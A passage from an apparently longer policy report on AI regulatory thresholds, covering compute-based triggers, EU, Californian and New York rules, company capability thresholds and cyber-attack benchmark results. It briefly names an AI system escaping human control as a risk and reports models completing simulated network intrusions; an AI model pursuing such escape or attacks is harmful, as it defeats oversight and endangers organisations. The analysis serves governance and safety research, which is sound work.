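This method also makes different thresholds comparable. A company that sets its thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons separately may unknowingly accept far more risk from one than from the other. Koessler and colleagues add that companies setting capability thresholds in 2024 seemed to consider mainly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and to neglect how likely that harm was. Such thresholds can be too strict, because criminals may never get access to the model or may face good defences.

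Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates for AI are too unreliable to determine thresholds on their own. They recommend that companies use them as one consideration among several and base most decisions on capability thresholds. Even in older industries, the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have systematically compared costs with benefits.

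The objection shows that drawing a line requires some view of how harm comes about, but that view can be much simpler than a pathway model. If the regulator believes only that more capable models are generally more dangerous, she can rank them without estimating any probabilities. She can then draw the line so that she examines any model clearly more capable than those that people have used widely for a year without serious harm. Or, if her staff can examine only ten models a year, she can choose the ten most capable. Either method is a reasonable basis for requiring tests, though neither shows that the models below the line are safe. A developer facing a ban, however, could fairly ask what harm the ban would prevent.

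### A threshold as a screening test

A regulator can judge a threshold as a doctor judges a screening test, by how many dangerous cases it finds and how many harmless ones it wrongly flags. In an invented example, 5 of 100 AI models are dangerous, and 4 of those fall above the threshold along with 10 harmless models. Of the 14 models above the threshold, 4 are dangerous, or 29%. Of the 86 below it, 1 is dangerous, or about 1.2%. A model above the threshold is probably harmless, but it is about 25 times as likely to be dangerous as a model below it.

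If the regulator lowers the threshold, she catches all 5 dangerous models and 30 harmless ones. If she raises it, she catches only 2 of each. To choose, she needs to know what each kind of error costs. Suppose each dangerous model she misses causes $500 million of harm and each one she catches causes none. Catching a harmless model might lead to a test that costs $1 million or a ban that costs $200 million in lost benefits.

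| Line | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models caught | Total cost if caught models face a test | Total cost if caught models face a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 2 | $1,502 million | $1,900 million |
| Middle | 1 | 10 | $510 million | $2,500 million |
| Low | 0 | 30 | $30 million | $6,000 million |

The regulator has to decide what will happen to models that cross the threshold before she decides where to set it. The low threshold leads to the smallest losses if crossing it triggers a test, but the high one does if crossing it triggers a ban.

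In practice she would not know most of these numbers. Testing the 14 models above the line might show that 10 are harmless, but if nobody tests the other 86, the dangerous one among them will go unnoticed until it does harm. She could test a random sample of the models below the line, and a sample of 20 would have a 23% chance of including the dangerous one. She could also add a second way for a model to come under the rule. Bommasani and colleagues note that under the EU's AI Act, officials can consider a model's test results and number of users as well as its training compute, and a panel of scientists can alert them to models that the numerical rules miss.

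Unlike a disease, a developer can also respond to the test. Some developers may stop just short of the threshold to avoid the duties that apply above it. As more do so, fewer of the dangerous models exceed the threshold than when the regulator chose it.

### Thresholds that lead to pathway analysis

The European Union uses an easy-to-check threshold to decide which chemical sites need a pathway analysis. The rules are named after Seveso, an Italian town near which a factory accident released dioxin in 1976. The current version, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), bases a site's duties on how many tonnes of each dangerous substance it holds. For technical-grade ammonium nitrate, which is used in explosives, the lower tier starts at 350 tonnes and the upper tier at 2,500.

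A European Union summation rule stops operators from avoiding the upper tier by storing several similar substances, each just below its limit. The operator divides the amount of each substance by its limit and adds the results, and the site is in the upper tier if the sum is at least 1. For example, a site with 1,500 tonnes of technical-grade ammonium nitrate (0.6 of its 2,500-tonne limit) and 2,500 tonnes of the fertiliser grade (0.5 of its 5,000-tonne limit) is in the upper tier because its sum is 1.1.

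An upper-tier site can keep operating, but its operator must write a safety report showing that it has identified possible major-accident scenarios and taken the necessary measures. Inspectors must visit at least once a year, or every three years for lower-tier sites, according to Parltrack's *2010/0377(COD) Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances*. The European Commission counted 11,059 sites under the rules in 2022, about 43% of them upper-tier. Writing scenarios for several thousand sites is a large task, but far smaller than writing them for every business that stores chemicals.

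Tonnage is a good first filter because it limits what a site can release, as the contents of a reactor core do. Training compute and benchmark scores don't limit the harm a model can cause, so they are weaker guides to which AI models to analyse in full.

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI also have two stages. Under the AI Act, officials presume a model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds a fixed amount. Its developer can meet the resulting duties by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which is part of the code, defines risk modelling as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a risk might become real. Companies that sign the code must develop scenarios for each systemic risk, model them, and estimate the probability and severity of harm.

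The companies may then go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. They judge this against tiers they have defined in advance, mainly by what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, and the companies must add a safety margin for problems such as tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities. The first threshold, on compute, therefore leads companies to study pathways, and they use what they learn when applying the second threshold, on capability.

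The second stage leaves many choices to the companies. They may express the estimate as a number or as a word such as "moderate". Their methods must be "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, beyond best practice, but no particular method is named. Each company also chooses how much risk to accept, although it has to justify the choice. Two companies could therefore both follow the code and produce results that nobody can compare. Touzet and colleagues outline a stricter system in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance for society as a whole.

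A second stage reduces false alarms but adds misses. Of the 14 models above the middle line, 4 are dangerous and 10 are harmless. If the pathway analysis recognises 3 of the dangerous ones and clears 8 of the harmless ones, only 2 harmless models face restrictions, but 2 of the original 5 dangerous models are missed, one at each stage. The second stage cannot recover a model that the first line missed, which is a reason to set that line low. But a low line requires enough people to do and check the analyses. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

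### Marginal and absolute risk

Anyone who sets a limit on risk has to decide whether to count all the harm or only the part that a new model adds. In the first example of ransom attacks on hospitals, the absolute risk with the AI model was $60 million a year, and the marginal risk was the $44 million that the model added to the earlier $16 million.

Koessler and colleagues usually prefer marginal risk for harms that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. They would state the increase as an amount, not a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. For a harm that only AI could cause, such as an AI system escaping human control, there is no earlier risk to subtract.

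The baseline is hard to choose. A company could compare its new model with a world without AI, with all the models now available, or only with those of its competitors. If the baseline includes the latest models, the accepted level of risk can rise with each release. Suppose each new model may add up to $3 million a year to the expected harm from ransom attacks, compared with the best model already available. Starting from $16 million, seven releases can bring the total to $37 million. A single model that added the same $21 million would have broken the rule, but these seven all comply with it, and the total is still above the $36 million that the government was willing to tolerate.

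Some existing rules contain such comparisons. Amazon's threshold for cyberattacks, quoted by Jackson and colleagues, concerns help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". As public tools improve, a model has to be more capable to cross that threshold.

Under the EU's code, a company has fewer duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, it need not give outside evaluators free access. Two conditions limit how far safety can drift from one model to the next. The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor differences, and a reference model released after the code appeared in July 2025 must itself have passed a full assessment. A model already on the market by then can serve as a reference without that assessment if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its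 risks unacceptable.

The code also doesn't require companies to protect a model from theft if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model. But when one developer publishes a powerful model, the requirement lapses for every weaker model.

Koessler and colleagues also warn that if companies are allowed to include competitors' future models in the baseline, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

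Comparing a model with its competitors makes some sense for a single company, since withholding the model prevents little harm if criminals can use an equally good one. But a government that regulates all the companies can restrict every model of that kind, so it should compare the world in which companies release them with the world in which none does. It could fix the baseline at a particular date, or limit the total harm as well as each increase. Either would stop the drift, but a fixed baseline gets harder to estimate every year, because nobody can observe how much crime there would have been without AI.

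## Training compute as the trigger

Legislators in the European Union, California and New York use training compute to decide which AI models need closer attention. A developer can calculate the figure before training begins, but it may no longer be a good enough guide to what a model can do.

### Estimating the arithmetic

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in training, the computer does about two operations per parameter (one of the numbers that training adjusts) to make a prediction: a multiplication and an addition. It does about four more per parameter to work out how the numbers should change. Training compute is therefore roughly

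6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a smaller example from the European Commission's guidelines. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, as the formula predicts.

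An analyst can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time and speed. In another of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips come to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That implies about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, roughly half its advertised maximum. An outsider has to guess that fraction and may be wrong by half. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, think the exact method matters little while the compute used for the largest models grows about fourfold a year. The method matters more for a model close to the threshold.

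The formula needs adjusting for a "mixture of experts", a model that sends each token through only some of its parameters. If the 400-billion-parameter model used a tenth of them for each token, an outsider who knew only the total would overestimate its training compute tenfold.

### What the laws require

The model was trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of compute, well over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but well under the threshold of 10²⁶ in California and New York. With the same number of parameters, it would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach the higher threshold.

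The EU presumes that a model above the compute threshold poses systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, describe such risks as specific to the most advanced models and able to affect the European market significantly. A developer can contest the presumption, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or expecting to, and explain how it estimated the compute, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. It must also test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, and under the AI Act's timetable the Commission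 could begin fining developers in August 2026 for breaching them.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Developers of models above its training-compute threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and places similar duties on large developers, but gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Its main duties take effect on 1 January 2027.

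President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also set a federal threshold in the United States. Companies had to tell the government if they planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, describe how they protected it from theft, and share the results of safety tests. A lower threshold of 10²³ operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

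### Why compute makes a convenient filter

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available measure for choosing which models to examine, mainly because it correlates with ability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Models with lower loss are usually more able, which gives them more scope for harm. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 10,000 times as much as that of GPT-2, a far weaker model.

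None of these links is exact. Suppose, for illustration, that compute and low loss had a correlation of 0.8, as did low loss and ability, and ability and risk. If nothing else connected them, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5 (0.8³). Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

Training compute is known before training begins, and it also reflects a developer's resources. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million. These figures include only chip rental for the final training run, at an optimistic price. Most universities and small companies therefore stay below the threshold without needing an exemption.

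They also argue that outsiders could check the figure. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, without seeing the customer's code or data. But in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the European and American rules relied on developers' own figures, and that no government had set up an independent technical way to verify them.

Because compute is such a crude guide, Heim and Koessler want it to trigger only notification, testing, risk assessment and a few precautions. They think a developer should be able to drop the precautions if tests show they are unnecessary, and that decisions about stricter safeguards should depend on what the model can do.

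### Small models that beat large ones

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that training compute does not track risk closely enough to serve as a trigger, and calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She shows that small models were improving fast. On a public leaderboard of language models, the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older BLOOM, with 176 billion.

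These comparisons are weaker evidence against using compute as a trigger than they appear, because they compare parameter counts rather than training compute. By the formula, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, while one with 176 billion parameters and 0.4 trillion tokens takes only 4.2 × 10²³. The smaller model had more training compute, so Heim and Koessler would expect it to perform better. Hooker attributes much of the progress to better data and training methods. These are a more serious problem for a fixed compute threshold, since both let developers do more with the same compute.

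She also objects that no government had justified its choice of number. Ideally, a threshold would mark the scale at which scientists expect some danger to appear, but she argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities emerge at which scale. For example, a model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded the executive order's biological threshold sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. Heim and Koessler share some of this doubt. They are unsure that compute thresholds suit biological tools, for which researchers have established few scaling laws.

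Hooker adds that safety work does not affect compute. If two developers use the same amount of compute, and only one trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, both models are on the same side of the threshold. This would be a strong objection to a rule that treated compute as a measure of risk, but it is weaker against a rule that requires developers to test their models, because the tests can reveal the difference.

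### Compute after the first stage of training

In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages usually used about 1% as much compute. Apart from a small robotics model, the highest figure they knew of was about 14%.

That advice is now outdated because developers make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In July 2025 the AI company xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the scale of pre-training. If the two stages use equal amounts of compute, counting only pre-training misses half the total. The European and Californian laws are less affected because their totals include later training.

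But total training compute has become harder to interpret. Heim and Koessler pointed out that scaling laws describe pre-training, so there was little evidence about what a total that included later stages would predict. Two models with the same total could differ a good deal in ability if their developers divided the compute differently between the stages.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. OpenAI published neither figure. GPT-5 was still the more capable model, apparently because OpenAI gained more from reinforcement learning than it would have from a larger pre-training run.

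If it is right, it weakens an argument that defenders of thresholds made in the GPT-4 era. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear there first. A threshold can still work as a filter when the most capable model isn't the one trained with the most compute, as long as that model exceeds the threshold. GPT-5 was probably above the European threshold, but it is less clear whether it was above 10²⁶.

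Models can also use more compute after training, by working on a problem for longer before they answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make the whole approach fail, because a model below the threshold might then perform as well as one above it. But a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual compute might be unable to use most of it, because performance levels off until researchers find better methods. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that neither the European threshold nor the revoked American one accounted for the compute used to run a model.

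Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, also weakens the link between compute and ability, because the small model benefits from the larger one's training. Under the Commission's guidelines, officials add the larger model's compute to the small model's when deciding whether the small model counts as a general-purpose model. This accounts for the source of the small model's ability but can overstate it, since a distilled model is usually weaker than its source.

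The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company takes on a developer's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that threshold is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning uses around 1% of the original compute, so the duties stay with the original developer.

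In 2024, Hooker identified distillation and the compute used to run a model as gaps in using training compute as a trigger, and later work has supported her. Ansari goes further, calling the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". That is fair if "determines" means that nothing else matters. Heim and Koessler claimed only that compute and capability are correlated, which the evidence has weakened but not overturned. They also expected any change to be gradual, but the change with reinforcement learning took only about a year.

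### What better algorithms do to a fixed line

Even if developers trained models in the same stages every year, the models at a fixed compute line would become more capable over time. Researchers keep finding better model designs and training methods, so a given level of ability takes less compute each year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, an ability that first needed 10²⁶ FLOP needs 10²⁶ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, two years later. At sixfold a year, it needs 10²⁶ ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, which is below the European line.

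Nobody knows the true rate. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years for what took 10²⁶ FLOP | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6× | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 60× | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

Estimates differ partly because researchers, as Heim and Koessler note, have not agreed on a measure of performance or on when in a model's development to apply it. A rate based on predicting text can differ from one based on exam questions. Including the later stages of training can raise the estimate, since they may add a lot of ability for little compute.

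The highest estimate, sixtyfold a year, is hard to believe as a general trend. At that rate, an ability that cost $70 million in rented chips would cost about $20,000 two years later, even if chips got no cheaper. Progress may have been that fast on particular tests or for short periods. But even at the lowest rate in the table, a threshold set at 10²⁶ to catch a particular ability would miss new models with that ability within months, unless their developers used more compute than they needed.

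Regulators can't keep up simply by lowering the threshold, because the number of models above it is growing too. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast in April 2025 that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Hooker complained in 2024 that the American threshold covered no model in use, but the forecast suggests that officials will have more models above the threshold than they can examine properly.

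Heim and Koessler describe reasons to raise or lower the compute threshold. A regulator might lower it as better algorithms make models below it more capable. The regulator could raise it after learning that models just above it are harmless, or because hospitals and banks have improved their defences. Raising it to spare small companies is also possible, but this would mean accepting more risk to reduce paperwork.

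### Repairs to the trigger

The simplest fix is to update the threshold regularly. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Heim and Koessler think the mention of hardware may be a mistake. Cheaper chips let more companies reach the threshold, but they don't make a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP any more dangerous.

The Act also has no formula for changing the threshold, as Ansari points out in the paper on hardware. He reports that *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends raising it to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically. A regulator who wanted the threshold to track a fixed level of ability would lower it instead, so the Commission first has to decide what the threshold is for. In California, a state department must recommend changes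 to the definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

Hooker would set the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year, so that it moves automatically. She would also replace compute alone with an index of several measures. If 200 models appeared in a year and the threshold were the 95th percentile, officials would examine ten, a workload they could plan for. However, they would examine ten whether all 200 were harmless or all were dangerous. One of the main attractions of compute was that developers could be sure before training whether a model would exceed the threshold. They would lose that certainty under Hooker's proposal, because the threshold would depend on what other companies released.

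The total compute used to run a model reflects how much people use it, not how capable it is. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the 400-billion-parameter model uses about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. After 45 trillion tokens, running it would have taken as much compute as training it did, and a popular model could reach that total by answering simple questions. A limit on compute per task would track the danger more closely, but whether a model exceeded it would depend on what each user did. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests that training-compute thresholds might still work if regulators added a second, lower threshold to the one at 10²⁶ FLOP. This would cover more models that could become dangerous with extra compute, but also many that would not.

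Other proposals would regulate the company instead of the model. A company that spends heavily on AI would remain covered however it divided its compute between pre-training, reinforcement learning and use. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives another reason to look at whole companies: harm can arise from a model that a company uses internally and never releases. Auditors would therefore also examine how the company protects its secrets and makes safety decisions.

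A threshold set in dollars also shifts over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At that rate, a company could train with twice as much compute after two years and stay under the same spending threshold. The cost of reaching a fixed compute threshold would halve over the same period, which would bring in smaller companies. California uses both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold.

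Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments be ready to replace training compute with another measure, and not only change the threshold. That seems wise, since reinforcement learning changed what total training compute means, although people still calculate it the same way.

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a filter doesn't need to be accurate, because it only selects whom to examine. This answers many of Hooker's objections. Ansari considers training thresholds useful for a first selection, though insufficient on their own. The reply is most persuasive when the duties are light and officials can also reach models below the threshold, as the Commission can by designating them. The reply doesn't address capable models below the threshold that nobody notices, and better algorithms will make such models more common.

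### A cap on training

Some people propose using the same compute threshold as a limit that no developer may exceed. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system in which governments prohibit training above a certain amount of compute. They would gather all large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and let other countries verify their compliance. People could keep using existing models. Barnett wants governments to preserve the ability to impose this cap, at relatively small cost, but does not argue that they should impose it now.

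He wants to stop dangerous models at the training stage because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few are enough to run it. Other countries also can't be sure that a developer has deleted every copy of a trained model. By contrast, when a threshold serves as a filter, a developer that crosses it can finish training and then work out with the regulator how dangerous the model is.

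A cap on training compute, like any ban, needs stronger evidence than a rule that only requires tests. The correlation between compute and ability is not enough, because it does not show that harm begins at any particular amount of compute. A cap also lets developers train a dangerous model that uses less compute than the limit, and nobody has to examine that model unless another rule requires it.

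Better algorithms also undermine a cap faster. At the chip speed in the Commission's example, a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 26,000 H100s. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, about 2,900 would be enough for the same ability after two years. If they became six times as efficient each year, about 730 would be enough. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. Barnett therefore thinks that a cap meant to last more than a few months would also need restrictions on AI research. A government that only wants to know which models to test can leave research unrestricted and lower its threshold when too many capable models fall below it.

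## Measured capability as the trigger

Training compute is only a rough guide to what an AI model can do, so several companies test for dangerous abilities directly. Their rules require specific safeguards if a model has a given ability. For example, if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, its developer must filter questions about such weapons and protect the model from theft. Some rules also require a pause if the developer can't provide these safeguards. According to a METR count cited by Anterola and colleagues, nine of twelve companies' policies had conditions for halting a model's release, and eight had conditions for halting its development.

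With measured capability as the trigger, a developer only has to recognise when a model has a given ability and know which safeguards are good enough, without anyone having to forecast when that ability will appear.

### From a threat to a decision

Anthropic's rule on biological and chemical weapons uses measured capability as its trigger. In the company's threat model, a person with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, uses an AI model to make and release a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic set its threshold at the ability to help such a person significantly, then tested its models with biology questions and with trials that compared people who had AI help with people who did not.

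The results for Claude Opus 4 did not show that a novice could make a weapon, but Anthropic could no longer rule it out. In May 2025 Anthropic therefore treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold and added safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. These include classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers, exemptions for trusted users, and stronger protection against theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which announced a later revision, credits the rule with pushing the company to build better classifiers and says the safeguards were affordable.

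The written threshold covered models that can give significant help, but Anthropic acted when a model might be able to. That is sensible when the safeguards impose little burden, though a long pause would be harder to justify on the same evidence.

Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but this mostly didn't happen. It blames a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Longer studies, including a laboratory trial that Anthropic supported, were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended.

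### Abilities and outcomes

Companies' thresholds differ in what they describe. The table paraphrases Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's framework, relying on quotations in Anterola and colleagues for the last two. Where a company has two thresholds for weapons or cyberattacks, the table gives the lower one.

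| Company and version | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | AI research done by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training | None | The model could replace all the company's researchers, or automation doubles the pace of AI progress |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The model gives novices meaningful help with known threats | The model automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | A new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months |
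| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help to people with low to medium resources adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Help with high-impact attacks adds expected harm "at severe scale" | AI progress becomes substantially faster than its historical rate |

OpenAI's cyber threshold describes an ability, which a tester can check by giving the model a target. Google DeepMind's describes an outcome, so applying it requires a pathway model to estimate who would use the AI, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. A model that can automate attacks but costs more to run than criminals could earn from them would cross OpenAI's threshold but might stay below Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's biological threshold combines ability and outcome, because the model's help has to be with weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 starts from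 catastrophic outcomes and assesses models by whether they would "uniquely enable" a scenario that leads to one.

Some of these thresholds have a fixed baseline, which prevents the drift that comes from comparing each model with the previous one. OpenAI measures the help a model gives a novice against the tools available in 2021. For a higher threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

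*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without giving them a measurable meaning. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, so their thresholds cover little beyond the dangers they had already listed.

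The grades cover what companies have promised rather than what they do, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 revisions. One of the graders had also helped write the scheme that the criteria come from. But the grades are informative for a regulator who wants to hold companies to their frameworks, because that regulator has to work with the written promises.

### Wording that nobody can apply with confidence

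In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission in the card that "it is hard to be confident" whether a model crosses the lower biological and chemical threshold.

Better tests would solve only part of this problem. Suppose tests showed that a model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from one in a million to one in 100,000. That is a tenfold increase, but it adds only nine chances in a million. Whether it counts as "significant" help depends on how many people would try and how much harm each success would do. Applying a capability threshold of this kind therefore requires an estimate of expected harm as well as a measurement of what the model can do.

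The higher threshold originally covered significant help to expert teams working on weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19. Anthropic wrote that "many models already" gave such help under a literal reading of this wording, but that this reading missed the danger it had in mind. In May 2026 it reworded the threshold to cover a model that can stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists (perhaps hundreds of people) whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

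The new wording is better, since a good textbook also helps an expert team and nobody would restrict a textbook for that reason. It also names the step that Anthropic thinks holds such teams back, so it relies more openly on a view of the pathway to harm. But Anthropic changed the threshold after acknowledging that models had already crossed the old one if it was read literally. Setting a threshold in advance is supposed to stop a company from arguing it away later, and that protection is weak if the company can rewrite the threshold.

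### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, under this policy, Anthropic would pause if it couldn't provide the safeguards in time.

The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Each threshold still has a demanding safety standard, but Anthropic no longer promises to meet that standard alone. Instead, it sets public goals, grades its own progress, and publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

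Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models that cross its threshold for AI research in either of two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it has lost its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their precautions. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to its own judgement.

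Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. The thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, and governments had acted slowly. Some of the safeguards it had planned for later models may be impossible for a single company to achieve, and it cites a RAND report that describes protecting a model from the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

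Of these reasons, only the ambiguity concerns measurement. The others would apply even if tests were perfect. A better benchmark would therefore not bring back the old promise, though a law that bound every developer might. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected some people to be upset that the company had moved away from "hard commitments". He replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had said so. His reply is fair, but it also suggests that outsiders should have relied less on the original promise.

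### Ten attempts at a simulated network

Cybersecurity has better tests than biology, but a score still means little without the test conditions. On CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks built from real software flaws, the top success rate on the full set was about 20%. OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5 on a subset, using its own testing software. A rule covering any model that scored above 50% on CyberGym would have applied to GPT-5.5 or not depending on who ran the test.

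Anterola and colleagues prefer the AI Security Institute's test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. They took the 0.6 success rate in their harm estimate from this test. The table gives results for a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, except for GPT-4o, whose average is for a budget of 10 million.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
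| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The token budget matters because raising it from 10 million to 100 million improved models' performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails ten times at one budget may succeed at a larger one, which a well-funded attacker could pay for.

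Ten attempts also leave a wide margin of error. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 3% to 56% for two successes in ten, and 26% to 88% for six. If GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both had a true success rate of 40%, their results would still differ by at least four successes about one time in nine.

The published scores for Mythos Preview also differ. The institute first reported three complete attacks in ten attempts, and Anterola and colleagues take the six from a more recent evaluation. Chance could explain the difference, because a model with a true success rate of 45% would complete three or fewer attacks in about a quarter of such tests and six or more in another quarter. A change in the model or the test conditions could also explain it.

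The average of 22 steps probably belongs to the first evaluation. Ten attempts at that average total 220 steps. Six complete attacks would account for 192 of them, so the other four attempts would have averaged only seven, fewer than the much weaker Claude Opus 4.5 managed. With three complete attacks, the other seven attempts would have averaged about 18. On the earlier score, Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by only one success, so its clear lead depends on the later result.

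### April 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and classified it as "High" in cybersecurity. It added safeguards, set up a programme to give vetted users more access, and published its test results. Anterola and colleagues call this a working threshold. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had already treated that model as High in February as a precaution, and the model never completed the simulated attack.

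Anthropic had no cyber threshold when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. An earlier version of its policy had listed cyberattacks as a possible danger for which the right threshold and safeguards were unclear, and the February rewrite dropped the category. Anthropic still thought Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release to the public. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, the company gave access only to the US government and a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies.

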